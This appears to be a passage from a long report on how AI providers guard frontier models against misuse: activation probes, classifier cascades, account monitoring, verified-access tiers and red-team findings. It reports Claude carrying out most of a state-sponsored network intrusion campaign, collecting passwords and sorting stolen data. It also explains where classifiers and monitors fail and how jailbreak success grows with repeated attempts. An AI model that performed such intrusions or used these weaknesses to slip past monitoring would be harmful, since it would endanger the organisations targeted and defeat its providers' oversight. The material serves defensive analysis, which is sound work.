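The obvious way to save more computation was to replace the lightweight classifier with one that needed almost none. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. These carry information about what the text means, and the server already computes them to produce an answer. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input, so the provider does not have to run a second language model over the same text.

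Anthropic's probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ is a single list of the activations at that token from all the model's layers. *W* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and *b* to get a score. The function σ converts the score into a probability. A score of zero becomes 50%, a large positive score comes close to 100%, and a large negative score comes close to 0%. Training finds values for *W* and *b* that separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

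A single token can set off a high score by accident, such as the name of a poison in a question about a detective novel. The researchers therefore average the scores of the most recent *M* tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

In this formula, *z* is the score for one token before it is converted into a probability. If *M* is four and the last four scores are −3, −3, 5 and −3, the average is −1 and the estimated chance of harm is 27%, despite the one high score. If the scores are −3, 4, 5 and 4, the average is 2.5 and the estimate rises to 92%. Anthropic found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best. For everyday use, the researchers replaced the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that the server only has to store one number.

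The harder problem in training is that each exchange has one label, although the harm may start halfway through. For example, two conversations might open with the same harmless paragraph about farming, before one moves on to crop rotation and the other to making a weapon. Ordinary training would raise the probe's score for the opening in the weapons conversation and lower it in the farming one. The probe would end up giving the opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though it is harmless in both.

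The solution was to give most weight to the tokens where the probe sees the strongest signs of harm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t \cdot \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\ \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The loss 𝓛 is the penalty that training is designed to reduce. The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a standard penalty that grows as the estimated probability moves away from the label. The weights come from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to one, with the largest shares going to the highest scores. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Anthropic set it to 1.

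Suppose the averaged scores at three points in an exchange are −4, −4 and 3, meaning the probe classifies the beginning as harmless and the end as harmful. The softmax gives the last point 99.8% of the weight.

| True label of the exchange | Penalty if all three points count equally | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was correct to give low scores until the end, and the softmax weights leave it almost unpenalised. Equal weights would have penalised it for the low scores on the harmless beginning. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the softmax weights make the penalty about three times as large as equal weights would. This fits how the system works in practice, where one confident mistake is enough to cut off a harmless answer.

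Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The averaging and the softmax weights each helped, and the probe worked best with both. It also did better with activations from every layer than from only some, and that version let through about 1.4% of attacks. This was better than the cascade classifier that uses less compute and almost as good as the one that uses more. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers.

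Surprisingly, combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. When the systems ranked the same attacks, the probe agreed less with the compute-heavy classifier than the lighter classifier did. Combining two systems helps most when they make different mistakes. The probe uses the main model's activations, which may be why it catches some attacks that a separate model misses when it reads the same text.

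### The combined system

The final 2026 system puts these parts together. The probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The classifier's score can outweigh the probe's if it is far enough from zero. If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −3, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the system would let the exchange continue, although the probe alone would have stopped it.

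Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. It scored requests without affecting what users received. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic for a closer check, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. In live use, it would block 500 of every million requests, some of them presumably correctly.

If the screening step uses almost no compute, the average exchange should need 0.055 units, about an eighth of the 0.43 units for the earlier cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

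Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the combined system and made about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The researchers compared all four designs:

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguards (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
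|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most convincing result in the table. The combined system needs about a fortieth of the computing of the exchange classifier and less than a twenty-fifth of that of the 2025 design. If the safeguards in the first row increased the computing needed to run the model by about 23.7%, the figure measured in 2025, the new ones add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models. At that level, the added computing is no longer a good reason for a provider to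 leave some of its traffic unchecked.

The evidence that the combined system is harder to defeat is weaker, because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so finding only one is encouraging but could partly be luck. At the cascade's rate, the expected number is just under two, and one or none would turn up by chance about half the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions before it tested the cascade, and the designs guarded different Claude models. The table supports the claim that the combined system is about as robust as the cascade at an eighth of the cost. It is uncertain whether the combined system is more robust than the cascade, which experts did eventually defeat.

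Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from something other than exchange classifiers, cascades and probes, perhaps better training data, different thresholds or a different way of counting. The combined system also refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade did.

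### Topic filters and pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also runs its classifiers in two stages. In its system for GPT-5, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first decides only whether a conversation is about biology. If it is, a classifier that takes more compute checks whether the content is harmful. Anthropic's first-stage classifiers, by contrast, already look for signs of harm or a jailbreak.

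Recognizing that a text is about biology is easier than recognizing that its author wants to misuse biology, so a topic filter can probably be simple and still miss very little. But it also has to forward every harmless conversation about the subject for further checking, including a student's homework on viruses. This works well if few conversations are about the subject. The filter would screen out much less in cybersecurity, because a large share of paying users are programmers and much of their work touches on security.

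OpenAI kept this design for GPT-5.6 and extended it to cybersecurity. The model came in three sizes, named Sol, Terra and Luna. The AI security vendor NeuralTrust describes the closer check as a "safety reasoner", a model that OpenAI trained to reason about the content it examines. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which monitor the model on sensitive subjects and can intervene.

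DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that these classifiers run while the model is writing. When one flags a possible problem, the system pauses the answer, and a separate reasoning model decides whether to release it. A false alarm therefore means only a short wait for a harmless user, provided that the reasoning model gets it right. Like the combined score in Anthropic's system, this review keeps a lightweight classifier from blocking anyone by itself.

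OpenAI says the new safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cybersecurity activity than those on earlier models. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the activity was actually harmful. When the safeguards block a harmless user in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can manually retry the request on a less capable model. OpenAI built on the same system for GPT-6 Astra and put more work into refusal training and tracking misuse across several conversations.

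### Google's probes for Gemini

In Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not test probes on the model's answers. Their findings helped Google put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

Long inputs were the main difficulty for the Gemini probes. A user can give Gemini an entire codebase of up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only one line of it. Probes that average over the whole input miss that line because the rest of the input dilutes its signal. Training on very long inputs solved the problem but made training 22 times more expensive.

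The researchers looked instead for probes that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. The one they chose for further tests slides a window of ten tokens along the input, takes a weighted average within each window and keeps the highest result. Anthropic's probe similarly averages over nearby tokens, and one high average is enough to trigger the next check.

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with several versions of Gemini that they had simply instructed to act as classifiers. These are some of the error rates:

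| Classifier | Attacks missed in long inputs | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Automated red-teaming attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, averaging over the whole input | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe, with a sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
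| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

The sliding window almost eliminated the problem with long inputs. However, looking for the highest score can cause more false alarms on longer texts, because they have more places where one can occur. One of the other designs tested flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs.

Google's researchers chose the thresholds behind these figures by weighting some errors more heavily than others. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary requests. They counted a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack. A provider that chose its thresholds this way would raise false alarms for very few ordinary users and rather more security professionals, as the table shows.

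The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. The researchers also tested a cascade in which the probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. As at Anthropic, the cascade worked better than either part alone, in this case by making fewer errors. The margins of error overlap for most of these comparisons, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the cost saving is far too large for that to matter.

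None of the classifiers performed well against the automated red-teaming. The chosen probe missed 42% of those attacks and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and cite other research suggesting that doing so may be impossible.

These results are not comparable with Anthropic's, although they look much worse. Google counted single requests that its classifiers failed to flag, while Anthropic counted attacks that drew detailed answers to most of a list of questions. The subject also affects the results. Few people need to know how to purify a nerve agent, so a classifier can block nearly everything close to that subject without bothering many users. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often make nearly identical requests, and even Google's best probes misclassified a noticeable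 share of them.

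## Safeguards that look beyond a single conversation

A classifier that checks a single exchange can use only the text of the request and, at most, the answer. It cannot take into account who is asking, what they asked yesterday or what they will do with the answer. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal planning to extort the hospital would get the same score for the same request. Anthropic's newer classifiers judge the answer together with the request, but this does not help when both people would get the same answer.

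Legitimate and dangerous research can also look alike in biology. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and warns that sophisticated attackers use this ambiguity to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

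A provider can look for the missing information in an account's history or ask users to prove who they are and what they do before loosening the safeguards for them, and Anthropic and OpenAI do both.

### Watching an account over time

An account's history can make an attacker much easier to identify. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. Each such request then doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker.

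| Requests of this kind from the account | Probability that it belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 99% |

Twenty of these requests might justify closing the account, even though none would justify a block by itself. The calculation's assumption that every request is independent evidence is too optimistic. A malware analyst sends requests like these all day, so the twentieth provides little evidence beyond the first. Account monitoring will therefore make some honest specialists look like attackers.

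The provider also has to connect requests across conversations. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in several sessions and accounts. A provider that checked each interaction separately and then discarded it would miss such a pattern, so Anthropic stores traffic and looks for links across time and accounts.

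When OpenAI considers a GPT-6 Astra user high-risk, it makes the model refuse more of that user's requests and gives its monitoring systems more context from other conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where often no single message reveals what the user intends.

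Stricter refusals are milder than a ban, because someone OpenAI misjudges can still use Astra for most purposes. However, that person may find it hard to tell the stricter setting from the model's ordinary caution. OpenAI also monitors the model itself for unauthorised actions.

Providers can go further and cut a user off. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was expanding its enforcement so it could block traffic it identified as malicious. Anthropic expected this to hinder some legitimate security research. The company also has staff who study threats and look for new kinds of misuse, which a classifier trained on known kinds may not recognise. When they find a serious case, they can close the accounts, warn the victims and notify the authorities.

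### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic did all of these things in September 2025, when it discovered that a group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to break into computer networks. It disclosed the campaign that November, called the group GTG-1002, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 had about thirty targets around the world, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

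Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

Before Anthropic closed the group's accounts, the group had broken into a few of its targets and used Claude to collect passwords and extract private data, which Claude sorted by intelligence value. Anthropic could not recover that data by closing the accounts.

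The pace of the campaign made the delay more damaging. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its peak, the campaign generated thousands of requests, often several per second. A human team would have taken much longer to do the same work, giving investigators more time. Claude's mistakes slowed the group somewhat, as it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

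Monitoring failed to prevent these break-ins, but Anthropic's investigation identified the targets, so the company could warn them. An organisation that knows about a break-in can change its passwords and search its network for the intruder. Blocking a request leaves the attacker free to try elsewhere and does not alert the victim. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had the logs.

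Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, which did not name the victims, so outsiders can't easily check how much damage the group did or how much of it an earlier response would have prevented. The case is good evidence that a provider can find and end a serious campaign, but it does little to show how many campaigns providers miss.

### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

An investigation needs a record of earlier traffic, which Anthropic says is why it introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5. Thirty days of logs would cover an investigation as long as the one into GTG-1002. But if Anthropic noticed a campaign only after six weeks, it would already have deleted the earliest logs.

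Many businesses found the rule difficult to accept. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports on patients. Regulations often restrict who may see such material, and an Anthropic employee reviewing a warning might not be allowed to. Storing data with another company also means more contracts to change, more clients to notify and one more place it could be stolen from.

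On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* attributed the change to customers' concerns about how Anthropic would store and review their information. A customer can now keep the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the logged traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen logins. It sends any warning to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

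This arrangement works well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank whose login has been stolen, because the customer has good reason to act on a warning. It works less well when the bank's own staff are responsible for the misuse, because the bank would be investigating itself. Anthropic may also find it harder to connect activity at different companies when each company holds its own data.

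The system was still not generally available at the start of December 2026, so eligible Fable customers were still exempt from retention. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* extends a similar exemption to security customers who already had one, even though Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model. Anthropic has vetted these customers, which reduces the risk, but for now it has given up later review of some of the traffic where misuse could do the most harm.

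The exemptions mostly help large organisations. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that these large buyers chose to take part, so their views may not represent the whole market. An independent researcher who wants looser safeguards has to accept data retention.

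### Verified access at Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known verified-access programme, Project Glasswing, gave its first partners access to Mythos models in April 2026. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

Over the same period, the original Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, but not on Mythos. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the new programme by noting that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", including work that defenders need to do.

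The merged programme has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as of the start of December, with details from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Security teams, critical infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Penetration-testing firms and red teams, which test security by attacking it with permission | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |
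| What it unlocks | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks on computer systems and development of exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems and research into the most severe techniques |
| What stays blocked | Most offensive work | Ransomware and tests of high-risk safety systems | The activities that Anthropic prohibits for everyone |
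| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data or devices. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the usual biology classifiers still apply when a member asks about virology.

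Former Glasswing members went straight into Specialized Access. If all 200 or so organisations filled their 25 places each, about 5,000 people would have the loosest safeguards. Anthropic's rules set these limits for each organisation but give no total for the programme. Defense Access is probably by far the largest tier, because anyone on a paid plan can apply.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under these settings on CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges:

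| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The results fit the purpose of the tiers, since a defender investigating a break-in has little need to carry out a whole attack. On this kind of task, Red Team Access gives members essentially all of the model's capability. The model completed 68% of the attempts under that tier, and Anthropic reports 67.6% for the same model on the same test without safeguards.

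Life science professionals have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic describes its safeguards as "more permissive for biology-related work", so some restrictions on biology remain. Anthropic promised something like it in August 2026, and by November members could use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's announcements give no membership figure, and they contain far less detail than its cybersecurity rules on who qualifies and what stays blocked.

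### Verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI's equivalent for cybersecurity is Trusted Access for Cyber. *OpenAI Enforces Phishing‑Resistant MFA for High‑Privilege AI Accounts Starting June 1 2026*, by Black & White Path, describes the three levels of access under GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. Ordinary users had the standard safeguards. Authorised defenders could analyse malware, classify vulnerabilities and check patches with fewer classifier blocks. To carry out authorised attacks on computer systems, defenders needed the third level, which included a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and required stricter identity checks.

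Members at the third level probably benefited more from GPT-5.5-Cyber refusing less than from its greater skill. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6%, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

Daybreak, OpenAI's wider effort to equip defenders, includes a partner programme that lets vetted cybersecurity companies use OpenAI's models to protect their customers' systems. A small company with no security staff could benefit from a model through one of these partners without applying for access itself.

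For Astra, the relevant programme is Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI planned to open to defenders after a first group of testers. It did not say how many people either group would include. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with Daybreak Blue access used two previously unknown vulnerabilities to complete an attack in a test environment. OpenAI noted that the results did not represent the default version, which refuses such advanced work.

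### Small and foreign defenders

Verification favours organisations that already have credentials. To qualify for Red Team Access, a testing firm needs an industry accreditation, membership in a recognised body or recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these needs at least a year in business, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Individuals cannot apply for this tier.

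These conditions make sense for excluding a fake company that an attacker set up last month, but a legitimate new firm, or an expert who never took the exams, may be hard to distinguish from one in an application. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic acknowledged it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can now reapply after seven days.

Katie Moussouris's complaint that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos has less force now than it did in July. Since October, open-source maintainers and independent researchers with paid Claude accounts have been able to apply for Defense Access, which lets them use Mythos models for defensive work. Applicants must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. People who can't or won't do this remain excluded, and some researchers have good reasons for working under a pseudonym.

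Small organisations often buy their security from another company instead of running their own tests. Anthropic lets approved firms use the models for clients, but only if the client never writes prompts or sees the model's raw output. It also accepts some defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model, but does not yet accept security products that give customers more control. These restrictions reduce the chance that an unknown person gets access through a reseller, but they also prevent a small hospital from buying a security tool that lets it prompt the full model directly.

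Anthropic offers other help to defenders who lack money or staff. In October, it started free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers and provides frontier models to operators of power, water and transport systems (Anthropic, 2026). These programmes can find flaws for people who lack the time to apply for access and learn to use it. Anthropic concedes that defenders have not yet reduced the risk enough, partly because finding a flaw is now easier than dealing with it.

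Foreign defenders depend partly on the US government, which works with Anthropic on every review for Specialized Access. A foreign operator may not want to give details of its power grid to a review that involves another state. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the export controls in June, it said it had done so for "a set of US organizations", although Glasswing had partners in many other countries. OpenAI has tightened access for users in places it considers high-risk, according to Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*. Such a rule may keep out some hostile governments, but it also keeps out hospitals and banks in the same countries.

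### Stolen and misused accounts

Verified accounts are also worth stealing. Judging by the CyScenarioBench results, a thief with a Red Team login would get about as much from Opus 5.5 as someone who had defeated all its cybersecurity classifiers. The thief would also have an innocent organisation's name and history, which would make malicious requests look more normal. Anthropic has already seen attackers use stolen business logins and says this is difficult to detect without monitoring.

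Both providers therefore require members to secure their accounts. Since 1 September 2026, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Yubico, which reported the rule, sells such devices and has an interest in praising it, but this kind of login defeats the most common way of stealing passwords because a fake website cannot copy the passkey.

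Anthropic asks Red Team organisations for similar logins, as well as background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The organisations must also replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A stolen key would stop working within a week, although GTG-1002's pace suggests an attacker could do a lot of damage in that time. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, so the protection depends partly on their honesty and competence.

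A verified employee can still misuse the model. An identity check establishes who someone is and what job they do, but a penetration tester can make the same requests whether they are testing a paying client or attacking a company that never gave permission. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It can't check that approval from the conversation, so it keeps monitoring members' traffic and can withdraw their access at any time.

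Defense Access has lighter security requirements than the other tiers, which makes it easier for small teams to join but probably also easier for thieves to exploit. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require members of that tier to use phishing-resistant logins too, and will no longer accept long-lived API keys from them.

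## How hard the safeguards are to defeat

An attacker without a verified or stolen account has to find a jailbreak. No provider can prove that its model has none, so testers look for one and record how much work it takes. Their results depend heavily on how skilled they are, how much of the system they can see and what they count as success.

### What testers measure

Hours of expert work are the easiest measure to understand, because an attacker also has to spend time or pay someone else to. But the same total can come from very different efforts. If 100 people spend ten hours each, the total is 1,000 hours, yet none of them has spent 27 hours, the average for the four most complete attacks on Anthropic's 2025 classifier design.

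The number of attempts is a better measure for automated attacks, in which software writes a prompt, examines the answer and tries again. Each attempt takes little effort, so the practical limit is computing power. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure measures OpenAI's effort, not how much work an attacker would need to succeed.

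Testers also count how many forbidden requests one jailbreak unlocks. Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each step will spend far longer than one who has a universal jailbreak.

Finally, testers check how much of its ability a model keeps after a jailbreak. As Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4, a jailbreak can leave an attacker with a much weaker model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's testers first checked whether a cybersecurity jailbreak unlocked anything that OpenAI's policies forbid. If it did, they ran the jailbroken model on ExploitBench to measure its remaining skill.

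A jailbreak can be easy to find but narrow, or universal but damaging to the model, so a single number is a poor measure of its severity. Anthropic's draft severity scale has separate scores for what an attacker gains, how widely a jailbreak works and how much effort it takes.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard is to run a set of prompts that have worked before and report the share that the model refuses. That share overstates robustness, because the prompts don't change in response to refusals. Suppose a new model refuses 950 out of 1,000 old jailbreaks. An attacker whose prompt was among the 950 could keep rewording it or trying others until one worked. The provider has probably also trained the model on those jailbreaks or similar ones, so the model may refuse a much smaller share of new ones.

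OpenAI tried to limit this problem when it tested Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed sets came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. It also ran a test in which automated attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. If an attacker had 20 attempts, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test.

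However, the fixed sets probably exaggerate Astra's improvement. OpenAI built them from prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score poorly. A fair comparison would also include prompts that attackers developed against Astra.

The AI security vendor 0DIN compared three Claude models using its own collection of jailbreaks and reported that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The large drop suggests real progress, but Hall treats 11 as a minimum. All 11 were known before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic suspended the model within days, which left 0DIN little time to develop jailbreaks specifically for it.

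### What repeated attempts do

Shortly before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreaks therefore worked almost five times as often on Sol as on Astra (41% versus 8.5%). These figures are for the models alone, without the classifiers around them.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If *r* is the chance that the model refuses an attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

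$$P = 1 - r^n$$

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success against Astra | Chance of at least one success against GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 41% |
| 5 | 36% | 93% |
| 10 | 59% | over 99% |
| 20 | 83% | over 99% |
| 50 | 99% | over 99% |

An attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to get one success against Astra and two or three against Sol. Twelve attempts are not many for a person and are trivial for software, so refusal training alone would not stop a persistent attacker, even with a refusal rate above 90%.

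The calculation does not predict how often attackers would defeat the product OpenAI sells, mainly because it leaves out the other safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that classifiers caught 95% of the attempts that got past Astra's refusal training, and that their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. Only about 0.4% of attempts would then succeed, and an attacker would need a little over 200 attempts for the same 59% chance. Two hundred suspicious requests would also give OpenAI's account monitoring much more evidence than ten would.

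Real attempts are not independent either. If 8.5% of the prompts worked every time and the rest never did, sending the same prompt ten times would be no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better on the tenth attempt than on the first, and can reuse whatever works. OpenAI also picked prompts meant to be difficult for its models, so a typical attacker's first attempts would probably fail more often than these did. The test also counts a single unsafe answer as a success, while a serious attack may need dozens.

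### Tests by the British and American governments

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the longest public record of attacking AI companies' safeguards from the outside. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

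In biology, however, the safeguards had become much harder to defeat. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts found a universal jailbreak for the older system in ten minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The newer system required a new jailbreak, which took them more than seven hours to find, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far more time.

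Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the subjects that providers defend best. AISI often found jailbreaks for other subjects much more easily, even in the same model. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to defeat. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort each company puts into its defences, so a result for one provider is weak evidence about another.

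AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also tested safeguards while companies were still developing them. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the two bodies found universal jailbreaks in several versions of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that Anthropic changed the design as a result. AISI tested the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, in a collaboration that OpenAI described in September 2025.

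CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in certain conditions, allowed an attacker to control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. Its demonstration of the attack worked about half the time. Unlike a jailbreak, which lets a user endanger others, such flaws put the user in danger, so safety classifiers would not necessarily have helped.

Government testers often see more than an attacker would. Anthropic gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could tell how close each attempt had come to succeeding. An outsider without those scores would presumably need more time to find the same weaknesses. But Anthropic found that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations, so a short test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the safeguards are hard to defeat, even when the testers have privileged access.

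In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated attack had defeated both Anthropic's classifiers and the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5, and concluded that providers should also monitor many requests together. AISI's experts later spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak that, according to The Decoder, worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied for testing GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

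Six hours is slightly less than AISI needed for the newer system in its biology comparison. Cybersecurity is harder to guard, so the shorter time does not mean that progress has stopped. A fair comparison would require knowing how long AISI needed for a cybersecurity jailbreak of an earlier OpenAI model.

### Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic's best result is for Fable 5. Before launch, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty that paid them for finding faults, but they didn't produce a universal jailbreak. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that external red-teaming organisations then failed to find one too. Quartz (2026) gives Anthropic's total as thousands of hours, including work by the US government and AISI. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in its first test window but did not complete one.

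A thousand hours without a success gives a rough lower limit on the difficulty. If the participants found universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every 330 hours, they would have only about a 5% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours. Their true average is therefore probably longer than 330 hours, and far longer than the six hours AISI's experts needed for GPT-5.5.

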